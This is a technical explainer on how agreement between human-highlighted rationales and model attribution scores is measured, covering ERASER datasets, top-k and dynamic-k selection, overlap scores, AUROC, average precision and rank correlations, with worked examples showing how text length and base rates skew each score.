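# Measuring Agreement Between Human Rationales and Model Attributions

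## Human highlights, model attributions and the question of agreement

A text classifier is a model that gives a piece of writing a label, such as "positive" for a film review or "hateful" for a social media post. To study what lay behind a label, researchers often compare the words that people highlight as justifying it with the scores from an attribution method, which estimate how much each word influenced the model's output. They then report one figure for how well the two match, and they usually treat a higher figure as a sign of a better explanation or a more sensible model.

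The agreement score is hard to interpret because it depends on the length of the text, the number of words people marked and the formula used to calculate it. It can also be high for an explanation that has little to do with how the model works.

### What people mark and what methods compute

A human rationale is the set of words in a text that a person marked as the reason for its label. In text classification, collecting rationales goes back at least to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which aimed to get more out of each hour of annotation. Someone who labels a film review has already had to find the evidence, so highlighting it should take little extra work. The guidelines asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film, and to mark enough of them to be convincing.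 They also told annotators not to search for every such phrase, and allowed them to skim the plot summary. For three of the four annotators, labelling and highlighting together took roughly twice as long as labelling alone.

Other projects set stricter rules. The e-SNLI dataset contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). According to the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), annotators had to highlight at least one word of the premise for an entailment pair, but could highlight words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. They then had to write a one-sentence explanation using the highlighted words. Rationales partly reflect such instructions. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) report that e-SNLI rationales cover close to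 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones.

Annotators also disagree with one another. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a post in which three people marked six, eight and five words. Researchers commonly merge such highlights into one rationale by majority vote or by keeping every word that anyone marked, and the choice of method changes how many words count as marked.

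An attribution is a number for each token, where a token is the unit of text that gets a mark or a score, either a word or a piece of a word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list of *n* real numbers for a text of *n* tokens. Methods differ in where the numbers come from:

- Gradient methods compute how steeply the output changes when a token's numerical representation shifts slightly. Integrated gradients, a common variant, adds up such slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one.
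- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace tokens and record how the output moves.
- Attention methods read off the weights with which the model itself combines information from its tokens.

Attention requires the least extra computation of these, since the model already produces the weights, but researchers questioned it early. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took a film review and constructed alternative attention weights that put weight on entirely different words but left the prediction essentially unchanged.

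A human rationale is an unordered set of words, while an attribution method assigns a number to every token, including those that hardly matter. Measuring their agreement with a single figure therefore requires either reducing the numbers to a set of tokens or using a metric that can compare a set with a ranking.

### Why anyone compares them

One reason to compare model attributions with human highlights is to check that a model is right for the right reasons. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) describes a known flaw in the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI. Words about animals and the outdoors appear much more often in entailment pairs than in the others, so a simple model can predict the label well from the hypothesis alone, without comparing the two sentences. Its accuracy would look fine, but a comparison with human highlights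 might reveal that it relies on this shortcut. In content moderation the reason is more practical, because reviewers use highlighted words when they decide borderline cases. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) computes agreement separately for posts about each of eight demographic groups and reports the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

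Researchers also use agreement to rank attribution methods. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) ranks attention first and integrated gradients second on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts with human rationales. Such rankings have varied between studies. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) cite one study in which perturbation methods came closer to human preferences than gradient methods, and another that found the reverse. The studies differed in task, data and model, so both may be right, but they don't establish which method is best.

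Human highlights were first used to train classifiers. Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase removed, and required the classifier to be less sure of its label on each copy than on the original. With their largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. This use needs no agreement score, since the classifier's accuracy shows whether the highlights helped. Later work used highlights for both training and evaluation. *e-SNLI* (2018) introduced the dataset of that name and offered its highlighted words for supervising and evaluating attention models. Talukdar and colleagues trained a model to predict the human rationale, then reported that its attributions aligned better with human rationales. Such an improvement is some evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence that the model now reasons as people do, because the training aimed for agreement.

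The plausibility of an explanation is how well it matches what people consider the reasons for a prediction, while its faithfulness is how well it matches what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate that the answer was correct, but the highlights would not show what the model had used.

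The shortcut model for sentence pairs shows the opposite case. A perfectly faithful attribution would highlight its animal and outdoor words and score badly wherever people had marked something else. A low agreement figure therefore has at least three possible causes. The model may have relied on the wrong words, the attribution may be inaccurate, or the annotators may have stopped once they had marked enough. A high figure is no easier to interpret, since an inaccurate attribution can still highlight the words people marked. Agreement with a human rationale measures only plausibility. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, likewise notes that a human rationale alone cannot supply a ground truth for what a model relies on.

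Plausibility is still worth measuring because people have to read these explanations. A badly measured plausibility score misleads even those who only want to know how plausible an explanation is.

### The benchmark behind the usual scores

Most of the scores in use today come from the ERASER benchmark, which appeared at a conference in 2020. Before it, researchers tested explanations on different datasets with different measures, so nobody could compare the results. To create ERASER, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven existing datasets with human rationales into a common format, added more thorough annotations to some of them, and proposed a shared set of scores.

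| Dataset | What the label records | Mean tokens per document | Share of tokens marked (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.34% |
| BoolQ | the yes-or-no answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 6.64% |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 9.35% |
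| FEVER | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | how two sentences relate | 16 | 27.3% |

For explanations that select words, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores. The first, borrowed from computer vision, counts how many selected passages overlap sufficiently with human ones. The second is token F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected tokens that the human marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the explanation selected). For explanations that score every token, they proposed the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the whole ranking without fixing a cutoff. They measured faithfulness separately, by removing words and observing the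 effect on the model. They did not claim that these were necessarily the best metrics.

ERASER is outdated as a test of models, since its baselines ran on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and on even older components. But researchers still use its scores. In 2026, Muscato and colleagues wrote that evaluation of explainable hate-speech detection "commonly follows the ERASER framework", and Talukdar and colleagues reported AUPRC and an overlap score. An oddity in the formula for one of these scores therefore affects current results as much as old ones.

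The table shows that documents in Evidence Inference are about 300 times as long as those in e-SNLI, while the share of marked tokens is about 20 times smaller. If a method scores 0.5 on one dataset and 0.2 on the other, it may have done worse, or the lower score may only reflect these differences.

### Three kinds of skew

A text's base rate is the share of its tokens that the human marked, and base rates are low. Carton and colleagues found average base rates between 11.3% and 34.6% in six datasets, and the average in Evidence Inference is far below that range. An explanation that selected no tokens would agree with the human on nearly 99% of the tokens there.

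The base rate also depends on how the text is annotated and counted. In ERASER's validation data for film reviews, the original annotators marked 7.45% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in 50 reviews, the share was 19.1%. For e-SNLI, they report 27.3%, counting premise and hypothesis as separate documents, whereas Kamp and colleagues count each pair as one text and report 21 tokens with about 4 highlighted, or 19%. Two papers can therefore use the same dataset and the same score but have different base rates.

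Attributions are also lopsided in size, with a few tokens getting large values and the rest forming a long tail near zero. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with an invented example, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", in which "great" gets 1.00 and the other six words get between 0.01 and 0.06. The order among those six is close to noise, but any score that uses the full ranking counts it. *TAME* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly, reports that among 409,330 tokens of training answers, the top 5% held 32.4% of the total attribution and the top 10% held about half. Those numbers describe influence across a training set rather than on one label, so they support the general pattern but not any specific figure for classifiers.

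Vocabulary is also skewed. A few words such as "the", "of" and "is" make up a large part of any English text, but people rarely cite them as reasons and mark content words instead. Nguyen and colleagues found that verbs, nouns and adjectives made up 72.7% of the highlighted words in the e-SNLI test data and 78.8% in the development data. An explanation can therefore look human merely by avoiding function words.

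The same study tested a rule that discards common function words and scores each remaining word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence. The rule doesn't use the classifier, yet it matched the human highlights well, while the classifier's own attention weights matched them only loosely. This result casts doubt on using agreement with human highlights to learn about a model.

### A text of twenty tokens

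A short example illustrates these effects for every score. A person marked 4 of the 20 tokens in a text, so the base rate is 20%. These numbers are close to those of an average e-SNLI pair. An attribution method assigns a value to each token. When all 20 tokens are ranked from highest to lowest value, the marked ones come 1st, 3rd, 7th and 12th.

The long example adds 180 tokens to the same text. The person marks none of them, and each gets a lower attribution than any of the original 20. The marked tokens still rank 1st, 3rd, 7th and 12th, now out of 200, and the base rate falls to 2%, close to that of Evidence Inference.

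Suppose a researcher keeps the four tokens with the highest attributions, the same number that the person marked. In both versions of the text, two of these four tokens are marked and two are unmarked.

| | Marked by the person | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| **In the top 4** | 2 hits | 2 false alarms |
| **Outside the top 4** | 2 misses | 14 joint rejections (short) or 194 (long) |

Only the bottom right cell differs. The attribution kept 180 more unmarked tokens away from the top in the long text, but how much discrimination that took depends on the tokens. It takes some to leave tempting words at the bottom when a careless method would have picked them, and almost none to leave a plot summary there that no annotator would mark. If the added text is all plot summary of this kind, the explanation is no better or worse than before, so which scores change?

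## Turning attributions into a highlight: top-k selection and overlap scores

Scores that count overlapping tokens do not change, because they compare only the top four tokens with the marked tokens, and the 180 added tokens are in neither set. Two tokens are in both sets, so precision and recall are both 2/4 = 0.50 in either text. Token F1 is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the sum of the two set sizes, which is 4/8 = 0.50. Intersection-over-union (the Jaccard index) is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in at least one set, which is 2/6 = 0.33.

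None of these formulas includes the joint rejections. Plain accuracy, the share of tokens on which the person and the attribution agree, does include them, and it rises from 16/20 = 0.80 to 196/200 = 0.98 although the explanation is no better. This is a good reason to prefer overlap scores when marks are rare. However, overlap scores don't reward a method for leaving plausible but wrong words unmarked in the added text. F1 is also 0.50 for both texts, although getting two hits by chance is much less likely among 200 tokens than among 20.

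For a single text, F1 and Jaccard always rank any two selections in the same order, because Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1). Jaccard is lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal, so a Jaccard of 0.33 in one paper and an F1 of 0.50 in another may represent the same overlap.

### How many tokens to keep

An attribution ranks the tokens but does not fix how many of them to keep. For the ranking in the short example, with marked tokens in places 1, 3, 7 and 12, the choice of k has these effects:

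| k | Hits | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Every row also holds for the long text, since its top 20 tokens are the same.

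The simplest rule selects the same number of top-scoring tokens, k, from every text. Kamp and colleagues list earlier studies that used one or two tokens to look for known shortcut cues, and six in a fraud analysis task. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) used eleven, a quarter of the average sentence length in its data. A fixed k does not adjust to gaps between the scores. In the sentence about *Rashomon*, where only "great" has a sizeable attribution, a k of 4 also selects three words that hardly matter.

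A more principled choice is the average number of tokens that people marked per text in the dataset. ERASER (DeYoung et al.) used this rule in its faithfulness tests to decide how many words to remove, and later researchers also used it to measure agreement with people. It lowers the maximum possible score for any text where people marked more or fewer words than the average. In e-SNLI, people highlighted 4 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If k is 4, even a perfect ranking can score at most F1 = 2/5 = 0.40 when the person marked one word, and 8/11 = 0.73 when they marked seven.

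The average rationale length can also be badly wrong. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network to predict human highlights from a language model's attention weights and compared it with twelve existing attribution methods. Each existing method selected a fixed number of words, equal to the average rationale length in the dataset's training portion. For CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability, that number was 15. A language model had annotated the training sentences, whereas people annotated the test sentences. On the test sentences, the twelve methods had recall between 0.88 and 1.00 but precision of only 0.20 to 0.22, which implies that people had marked at most about three words per sentence. With selections that large, all twelve methods had similar F1 scores, between 0.32 and 0.36.

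Mihaila's own network selected every word with a predicted probability above 0.5 instead of using the fixed number, and its F1 on CoLA was 0.47. Judging by the precision and recall figures, it selected about twice as many words as people had marked, while the other methods selected more than four times as many. When Mihaila scored the rankings without any cutoff, some gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than the network on CoLA, so much of the network's F1 lead there may come from a better cutoff rather than a better ranking of the words.

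Setting k to the number of words marked in each text avoids these problems. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and a perfect ranking always scores 1. But this rule gives the method part of the answer, since the length of the human rationale is unknown for a text that no one has marked. If a person marked every word, any attribution would score 1. Providing the length does little harm when comparing two attribution methods that both receive it. It does matter when one of the methods must also determine how much to highlight, or when the score is meant to predict how good the highlights will look to users.

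Some researchers instead keep a fixed percentage of each text because they assume that longer texts contain more words that matter. Keeping 25% selects five tokens in the short example, for an F1 of 0.44, and 50 tokens in the long example, for an F1 of 0.15. Overlap scores are therefore unaffected by irrelevant text only if the rule for choosing k is also unaffected by it.

Instead of selecting a fixed number of tokens, one can keep every token whose attribution exceeds a threshold. Kamp and colleagues cite a study that used 0.1, and point out that attributions tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so the same threshold keeps fewer words in a long sentence. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) note in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* that some methods constrain the sum of their scores and others don't, so a threshold also means different things for different methods.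 Mihaila's threshold of 0.5 makes more sense because the network was trained on human marks to output probabilities, but Mihaila still had to keep the top word whenever none reached the threshold.

The treatment of negative attributions often gets less attention than the choice of k. A negative attribution means that a word counted against the predicted label. Schwarzschild and colleagues rank by absolute value, so with the scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, the second feature comes first. Kamp and colleagues take the highest values, which would put the third feature first and the second one last. The signed order seems better for comparison with human rationales, because people mark words that justify the label. Mihaila likewise excludes words with negative scores.

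The other decision is how many annotators must mark a token for it to count as part of the human rationale. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a token if at least half of the annotators who highlighted that post marked it. With three such annotators, two must have marked the token, but with only two, the rule keeps every word that either of them marked.

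### Dynamic k

Kamp and colleagues proposed to derive k from the attributions themselves, separately for each sentence and each method. They borrowed the idea from event detection in time series, where an event shows up as a peak. The procedure is as follows:

1. List the attributions in the order of the words in the sentence.
2. Compute their mean.
3. Select each token whose attribution is higher than that of both its immediate neighbours and also higher than the mean.
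4. The number of selected tokens is k.

In the invented sentence "A truly dreadful film with wooden acting", the words have attributions 0.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.2. "Dreadful" and "wooden" are peaks above the mean. The rule skips "truly", which has the second-highest attribution, because the word next to it has a higher one. A fixed k of 2 would select "truly" and "dreadful" and miss the remark about the acting.

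Dynamic k can never select two adjacent tokens, so if a person marked the phrases "truly dreadful" and "wooden acting", it can recover at most two of the four words. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks may not reflect how people group words into phrases.

To test the rule, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on e-SNLI and compared six attribution methods on test pairs with at least three annotators. Two methods, LIME and Partition SHAP, work by perturbation. The other four are Vanilla Gradient, which uses the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of both that multiply the result by the token's numerical representation. For the human rationales, they scored each token by the share of annotators who had marked it and broke ties at random.

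Their score, agreement@k, works for any number *m* of methods. The relevance *r*(*w*) of a token *w* is the share of the *m* methods that selected it. Then

agreement@k = (sum of *r*(*w*) over all tokens) / (number of tokens with *r*(*w*) > 0).

In the short example, with the person and the attribution as the two parties, the two hits each have a relevance of 1, and the four tokens that only one party picked each have 0.5. These sum to 4, and dividing by the six tokens gives an agreement@k of 0.67, compared with a Jaccard index of 0.33. For two parties, agreement@k equals (1 + Jaccard) / 2, so complete disagreement scores 0.50 rather than 0. With six methods compared at once, the minimum is 1/6. An agreement of 0.61 between two methods corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.22.

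Among fixed values of k, larger ones generally gave higher agreement, both between methods and people and between most pairs of methods. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because two selections that each contain nearly the whole sentence must overlap. But the increase varied by method. The perturbation methods matched people well at small k, while the gradient methods needed a larger k to come close. Keeping two tokens instead of eight could therefore change which kind of method appears more plausible, even with the same model and data.

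Dynamic k mainly helped Integrated Gradients and Gradient-times-Input, which multiplies the plain gradient by the token's representation. Gradient-times-Input's summed agreement with other methods was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4. Integrated Gradients gained 0.01 in both comparisons. Neither method gained anything over fixed values above 5. Dynamic k therefore improves on a badly chosen fixed k, but hardly at all on one that matches the average length of human rationales. It is still useful when there are no human rationales to set k from.

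The gains also come partly from selecting more tokens. Dynamic k kept 4.5 tokens on average for Partition SHAP but 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested this by shuffling each method's attributions within the sentence and applying the peak rule again. Integrated Gradients agreed more with its own shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59). They propose computing the mean over positive attributions only, which raises the threshold and reduces the average k for Integrated Gradients to 3.5. With this change, every method agreed more with the other methods than with its own shuffled scores.

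The 2023 paper concluded that the advantage of the other methods disappears under dynamic k. The 2024 figures do not support this conclusion for agreement between methods. Under the original peak rule, LIME and Partition SHAP still agreed with each other at 0.78, while no pair that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient-times-Input exceeded 0.60.

### Matching phrases instead of words

People often mark phrases, but a token count ignores where one phrase ends and another begins. DeYoung and colleagues therefore added IOU F1, which compares spans, or runs of consecutive tokens. A predicted span counts as a match if its intersection-over-union with some human span exceeds 0.5. They argue that requiring identical spans would be too harsh, because one extra token would prevent a match but rarely change the meaning. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match, recall is the number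 of matches divided by the number of human spans, and IOU F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose again that a person marked "truly dreadful" and "wooden acting" in the sentence about the dreadful film. The fixed selection ("truly dreadful") and the dynamic one ("dreadful" and "wooden") each contain two of the four marked words and no others, so both have a token F1 of 0.67. The fixed selection matches one human phrase exactly and misses the other, so its IOU F1 is also 0.67. The dynamic selection has an IOU F1 of 0 because each of its words covers exactly half of a human phrase, which does not exceed the threshold.

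On ERASER's film reviews, the two scores rank models in opposite orders. Each model has one part that selects some of the text and another that predicts the label from that selection alone. DeYoung and colleagues trained one such model twice, once with both human rationales and labels and once with labels only. They compared these with two models that can select only whole sentences.

| Model | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
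|---|---|---|
| Free selection, trained with human rationales | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Free selection, trained with labels only | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| Whole sentences, using BERT | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Whole sentences, using a simpler recurrent network | 0.063 | 0.139 |

The model trained with labels only has the lowest IOU F1 of the four and the highest token F1. Training on human rationales would therefore appear to bring the selections much closer to human rationales if a paper reported only IOU F1, but slightly further from them if it reported only token F1. The two versions classified the reviews about equally well, so classification performance does not settle the question.

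The length of the highlighted phrases probably explains the reversal. In the reviews where DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence, the average phrase was 12.8 tokens long. To match a 13-token phrase, a predicted span inside it must cover at least seven tokens. A model that picks scattered words from highlighted phrases can get many tokens right without selecting seven in a row. I inferred this from the scores without seeing what the model selected, and the training objective did penalize scattered selections. But the e-SNLI results fit this explanation. Highlights there average only 1.8 tokens, and the model trained with rationales scored nearly the same on IOU F1 (0.693) and token F1 (0.692).

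IOU F1 can also unfairly penalize an explanation that selects only part of the right phrase. Kamp and colleagues (2024) used a much more lenient measure. They divided sentences into short syntactic phrases and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one top-k token. Under dynamic k, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. One source of disagreement at the token level was the choice between an article and its noun. In 1,951 two-word noun phrases where Vanilla Gradient selected the noun, Gradient-times-Input selected the article 899 times, though both had arguably picked out the same thing. This leniency suits a task like e-SNLI, but in other tasks, as Kamp and colleagues note, the choice between modifier and noun can matter a great deal. A method that selected "film" from "dreadful film" would get full credit for the phrase while missing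 the word that carries the opinion.

### Measures made for comparing two attributions

To compare attribution methods with each other, researchers use a related family of scores that Krishna and colleagues introduced. Four of them count the features that appear in both methods' top k and meet some further condition, then divide by k. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the formulas. For example, suppose one method assigns four features the scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5. Ranked by absolute value, the first method's top three are features 2, 3 and 4, in that order, and the second method's are features 2, 4 and 3.

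| Measure | Condition for a shared feature to count | Value at k = 3 | Usable with human marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | none | 3/3 | yes |
| Sign agreement | same sign | 2/3 | only if every mark counts as positive |
| Rank agreement | same rank | 1/3 | no |
| Signed-rank agreement | same sign and same rank | 0/3 | no |

A human rationale has neither ranks nor signs, so only feature agreement carries over directly. Against human marks, it is precision among the top k tokens. If annotators marked only evidence in favour of the label, we can treat every marked token as positive. Sign agreement is then the share of the top k tokens that people marked and that have a positive attribution, which is a sensible check when tokens are ranked by absolute value. Ranks are harder to supply. When several people annotated a text, the number who marked each word gives a rough order, but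 three annotators can produce only four different values, and most words would share the same one.

### How much the choice of k changes a conclusion

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how sensitive these scores are, although it concerns tables and images and compares attributions only with one another. The paper reports repeated runs of SHAP, a widely used attribution method that relies on random sampling, on the same model and input. On a German credit dataset with 16 features, the top two features differed between runs in 14.3% of comparisons, the top three in 25.9%, the top four in 35.8% and the top five in 45.7%. A larger k makes the method look less stable here, whereas it raised agreement@k in e-SNLI. This is mostly because the scores are different. The SHAP comparison counts two sets as different if even one feature is replaced,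 and a larger set offers more opportunities for that. The pattern did not hold on a larger credit dataset with randomly sampled background data, where the top two features differed in 52.6% of comparisons and the top three in 49%.

Small values of k also make a score coarse. Hwang and colleagues point out that the Jaccard score of two top-three sets can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. In the short example with k = 4, one more hit would raise Jaccard from 0.33 to 0.60. A difference of that size in one text may result from two nearly equal attributions swapping ranks.

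The most reassuring evidence comes from Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in sources of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data, and measured how many of the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features the networks' attributions shared. The overlap values changed with the percentage, but ranking the sources of randomness by overlap gave broadly the same order, with occasional swaps between sources with similar values.

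This is less reassuring for comparisons of attribution methods. Apicella and colleagues compared networks under one attribution method at a time, so the scores were probably distributed similarly across networks. LIME and Integrated Gradients spread their scores differently over a sentence, and in e-SNLI the advantage of one over the other did depend on k. A ranking of attribution methods at a single k is therefore weak evidence unless it also holds at neighbouring values. Checking those values takes very little computation once the attributions exist.

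Even a well-chosen k discards most of the ranking. *MCIR* (2026), which presents a method for scoring features that depend on one another, uses one measure for the top features and another for the complete order, because two rankings can share their top features and still differ almost entirely below them. Overlap with human marks has the same limitation. If the marked tokens ranked 7th and 12th in the short example fell to 19th and 20th, every overlap score at k = 4 would stay the same.

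## Comparing whole rankings: correlations, threshold-free scores and top-weighted overlap

Scores that use the whole ranking do respond to such a drop. With the marked tokens at 1st, 3rd, 19th and 20th place, a marked token outscores an unmarked one in only 48% of pairs, down from 80%. These scores also don't require choosing k. They differ in how much weight they give the top of the ranking, and some give odd results when people have marked words but not ranked them.

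### AUROC and average precision

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unmarked one. For a text of *n* tokens, *h* of them marked,

AUROC = (pairs where the marked token scores higher + half the pairs where the two tie) / (*h*(*n* − *h*)).

The short example has 4 × 16 = 64 such pairs. The marked token in 1st place ranks below no unmarked tokens, the one in 3rd below one, the one in 7th below four and the one in 12th below eight. The marked token therefore ranks higher in 51 of the 64 pairs, which gives a score of 0.80. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5.

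Average precision (AP) goes down the ranking and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write it as

AP = Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ are the precision and recall at the *i*-th threshold. If no attributions tie, recall rises by 1/*h* at each marked token and stays put otherwise, so AP is the average of the precision values at the marked tokens. In the short example this is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/7 + 4/12) / 4 = 0.61.

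The two scores weight errors differently. If the tokens in 1st and 2nd place swap, AP falls from 0.61 to 0.48 but AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.78. If the last marked token drops from 12th to 20th place, AUROC falls to 0.67 but AP only to 0.57. AP therefore suits readers who look at the first few highlighted words, while AUROC measures how well the method separates marked from unmarked words across the whole text.

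Added text also affects AUROC and AP differently. The 180 extra tokens in the long example create 720 new pairs, and the marked token ranks higher in all of them, so AUROC rises to 771/784 = 0.98. AP stays at 0.61 because the precision at a marked token depends only on the tokens ranked above it.

Ferreira and colleagues warn that AUROC can look optimistic when people have marked only a small part of a text. Some of their own results fit this. They trained a sentiment classifier on single sentences from film reviews, without human rationales, and compared its attributions with rationales for three kinds of text:

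| Attribution method | Film-review sentences (about 25 tokens) | Yelp reviews (84 tokens) | Full film reviews (786 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the top layer | 0.356 | 0.519 | 0.700 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.279 | 0.371 | 0.496 |
| Gradient times input | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.581 |

AUROC rises with text length for all three methods, as it would if longer texts contained more words that are easy to reject. This is only suggestive, because a heuristic produced the rationales for the single sentences, whereas a language model drafted those for the Yelp reviews and the researchers then corrected them. The lowest AUROC, 0.279, means that marked tokens usually scored lower than unmarked ones.

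AP can depend heavily on how a method reduces its output to one number per token. Gradient methods first produce a number for every dimension of a token's numerical representation. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) combines these numbers by taking either their mean or their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. On e-SNLI, the gradient multiplied by the input had an AP of 0.395 with the mean, slightly below LIME's 0.407, and 0.651 with the L2 norm, almost level with the best method's 0.653. Positive and negative numbers can cancel out in a mean. Squaring prevents this, but it also removes the information about whether a word counted for or against the label.

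### Three correlation coefficients

Correlation coefficients range from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau compares tokens two at a time. A pair is concordant if both sides put the same token higher, and discordant if they put different tokens higher. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, the two common versions are

tau-a = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √(pairs untied on the first side × pairs untied on the second side).

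Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, while tau-b adjusts for ties. Each reversed pair lowers the score by the same amount, whether at the top or bottom of the ranking. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists six existing versions of tau, which differ mainly in how they treat ties.

Pearson's *r* uses the values themselves:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²).

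Pearson's *r* is highest when the two sets of values lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* applied to ranks, with tied tokens sharing their average rank. Like tau, rho depends only on order, but one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones.

### Why a perfect attribution cannot reach 1

In a human rationale, all marked tokens are tied with one another, and so are all unmarked tokens, so only the *h*(*n* − *h*) pairs of one marked and one unmarked token can be concordant or discordant. *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023), a study of word order, includes a proof that tau-a cannot exceed 1 minus the share of tied pairs. In the short example, only 64 of the 190 pairs are untied, so tau-a cannot exceed 0.34.

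The limit for tau-b follows from its relation to AUROC. Assume that no two attributions are equal.

1. AUROC is the share of the *h*(*n* − *h*) mixed pairs that are concordant, so *C* − *D* = (2 AUROC − 1) × *h*(*n* − *h*).
2. The number of untied pairs is *h*(*n* − *h*) on the human side and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 on the attribution side.
3. Dividing *C* − *D* by the square root of their product gives

tau-b = (2 AUROC − 1) × √(2*h*(*n* − *h*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))).

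The relation for rho takes one more step. Let *p* = *h*/*n* be the base rate.

1. The human ranks take only two values, and *r* does not depend on the units, so rho is the *r* between marks coded as 0 or 1 and the attribution ranks.
2. On average, marked tokens rank *n*(2 AUROC − 1)/2 places higher than unmarked ones. In the short example, the average places are 5.75 and 11.69, a gap of 5.94.
3. The covariance is this gap times *p*(1 − *p*). The standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the marks and √((*n*² − 1)/12) for the ranks.
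4. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

rho = (2 AUROC − 1) × √(3*p*(1 − *p*)) × *n*/√(*n*² − 1).

For large samples and a positive correlation, *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) gives an equivalent relation for tau-a, AUROC = 0.5 + tau/(4*p*(1 − *p*)).

Setting AUROC to 1 in these formulas gives the highest correlation that any attribution without ties can reach:

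| Score | Short example | Maximum | Long example | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| AP | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |
| tau-b | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| rho | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

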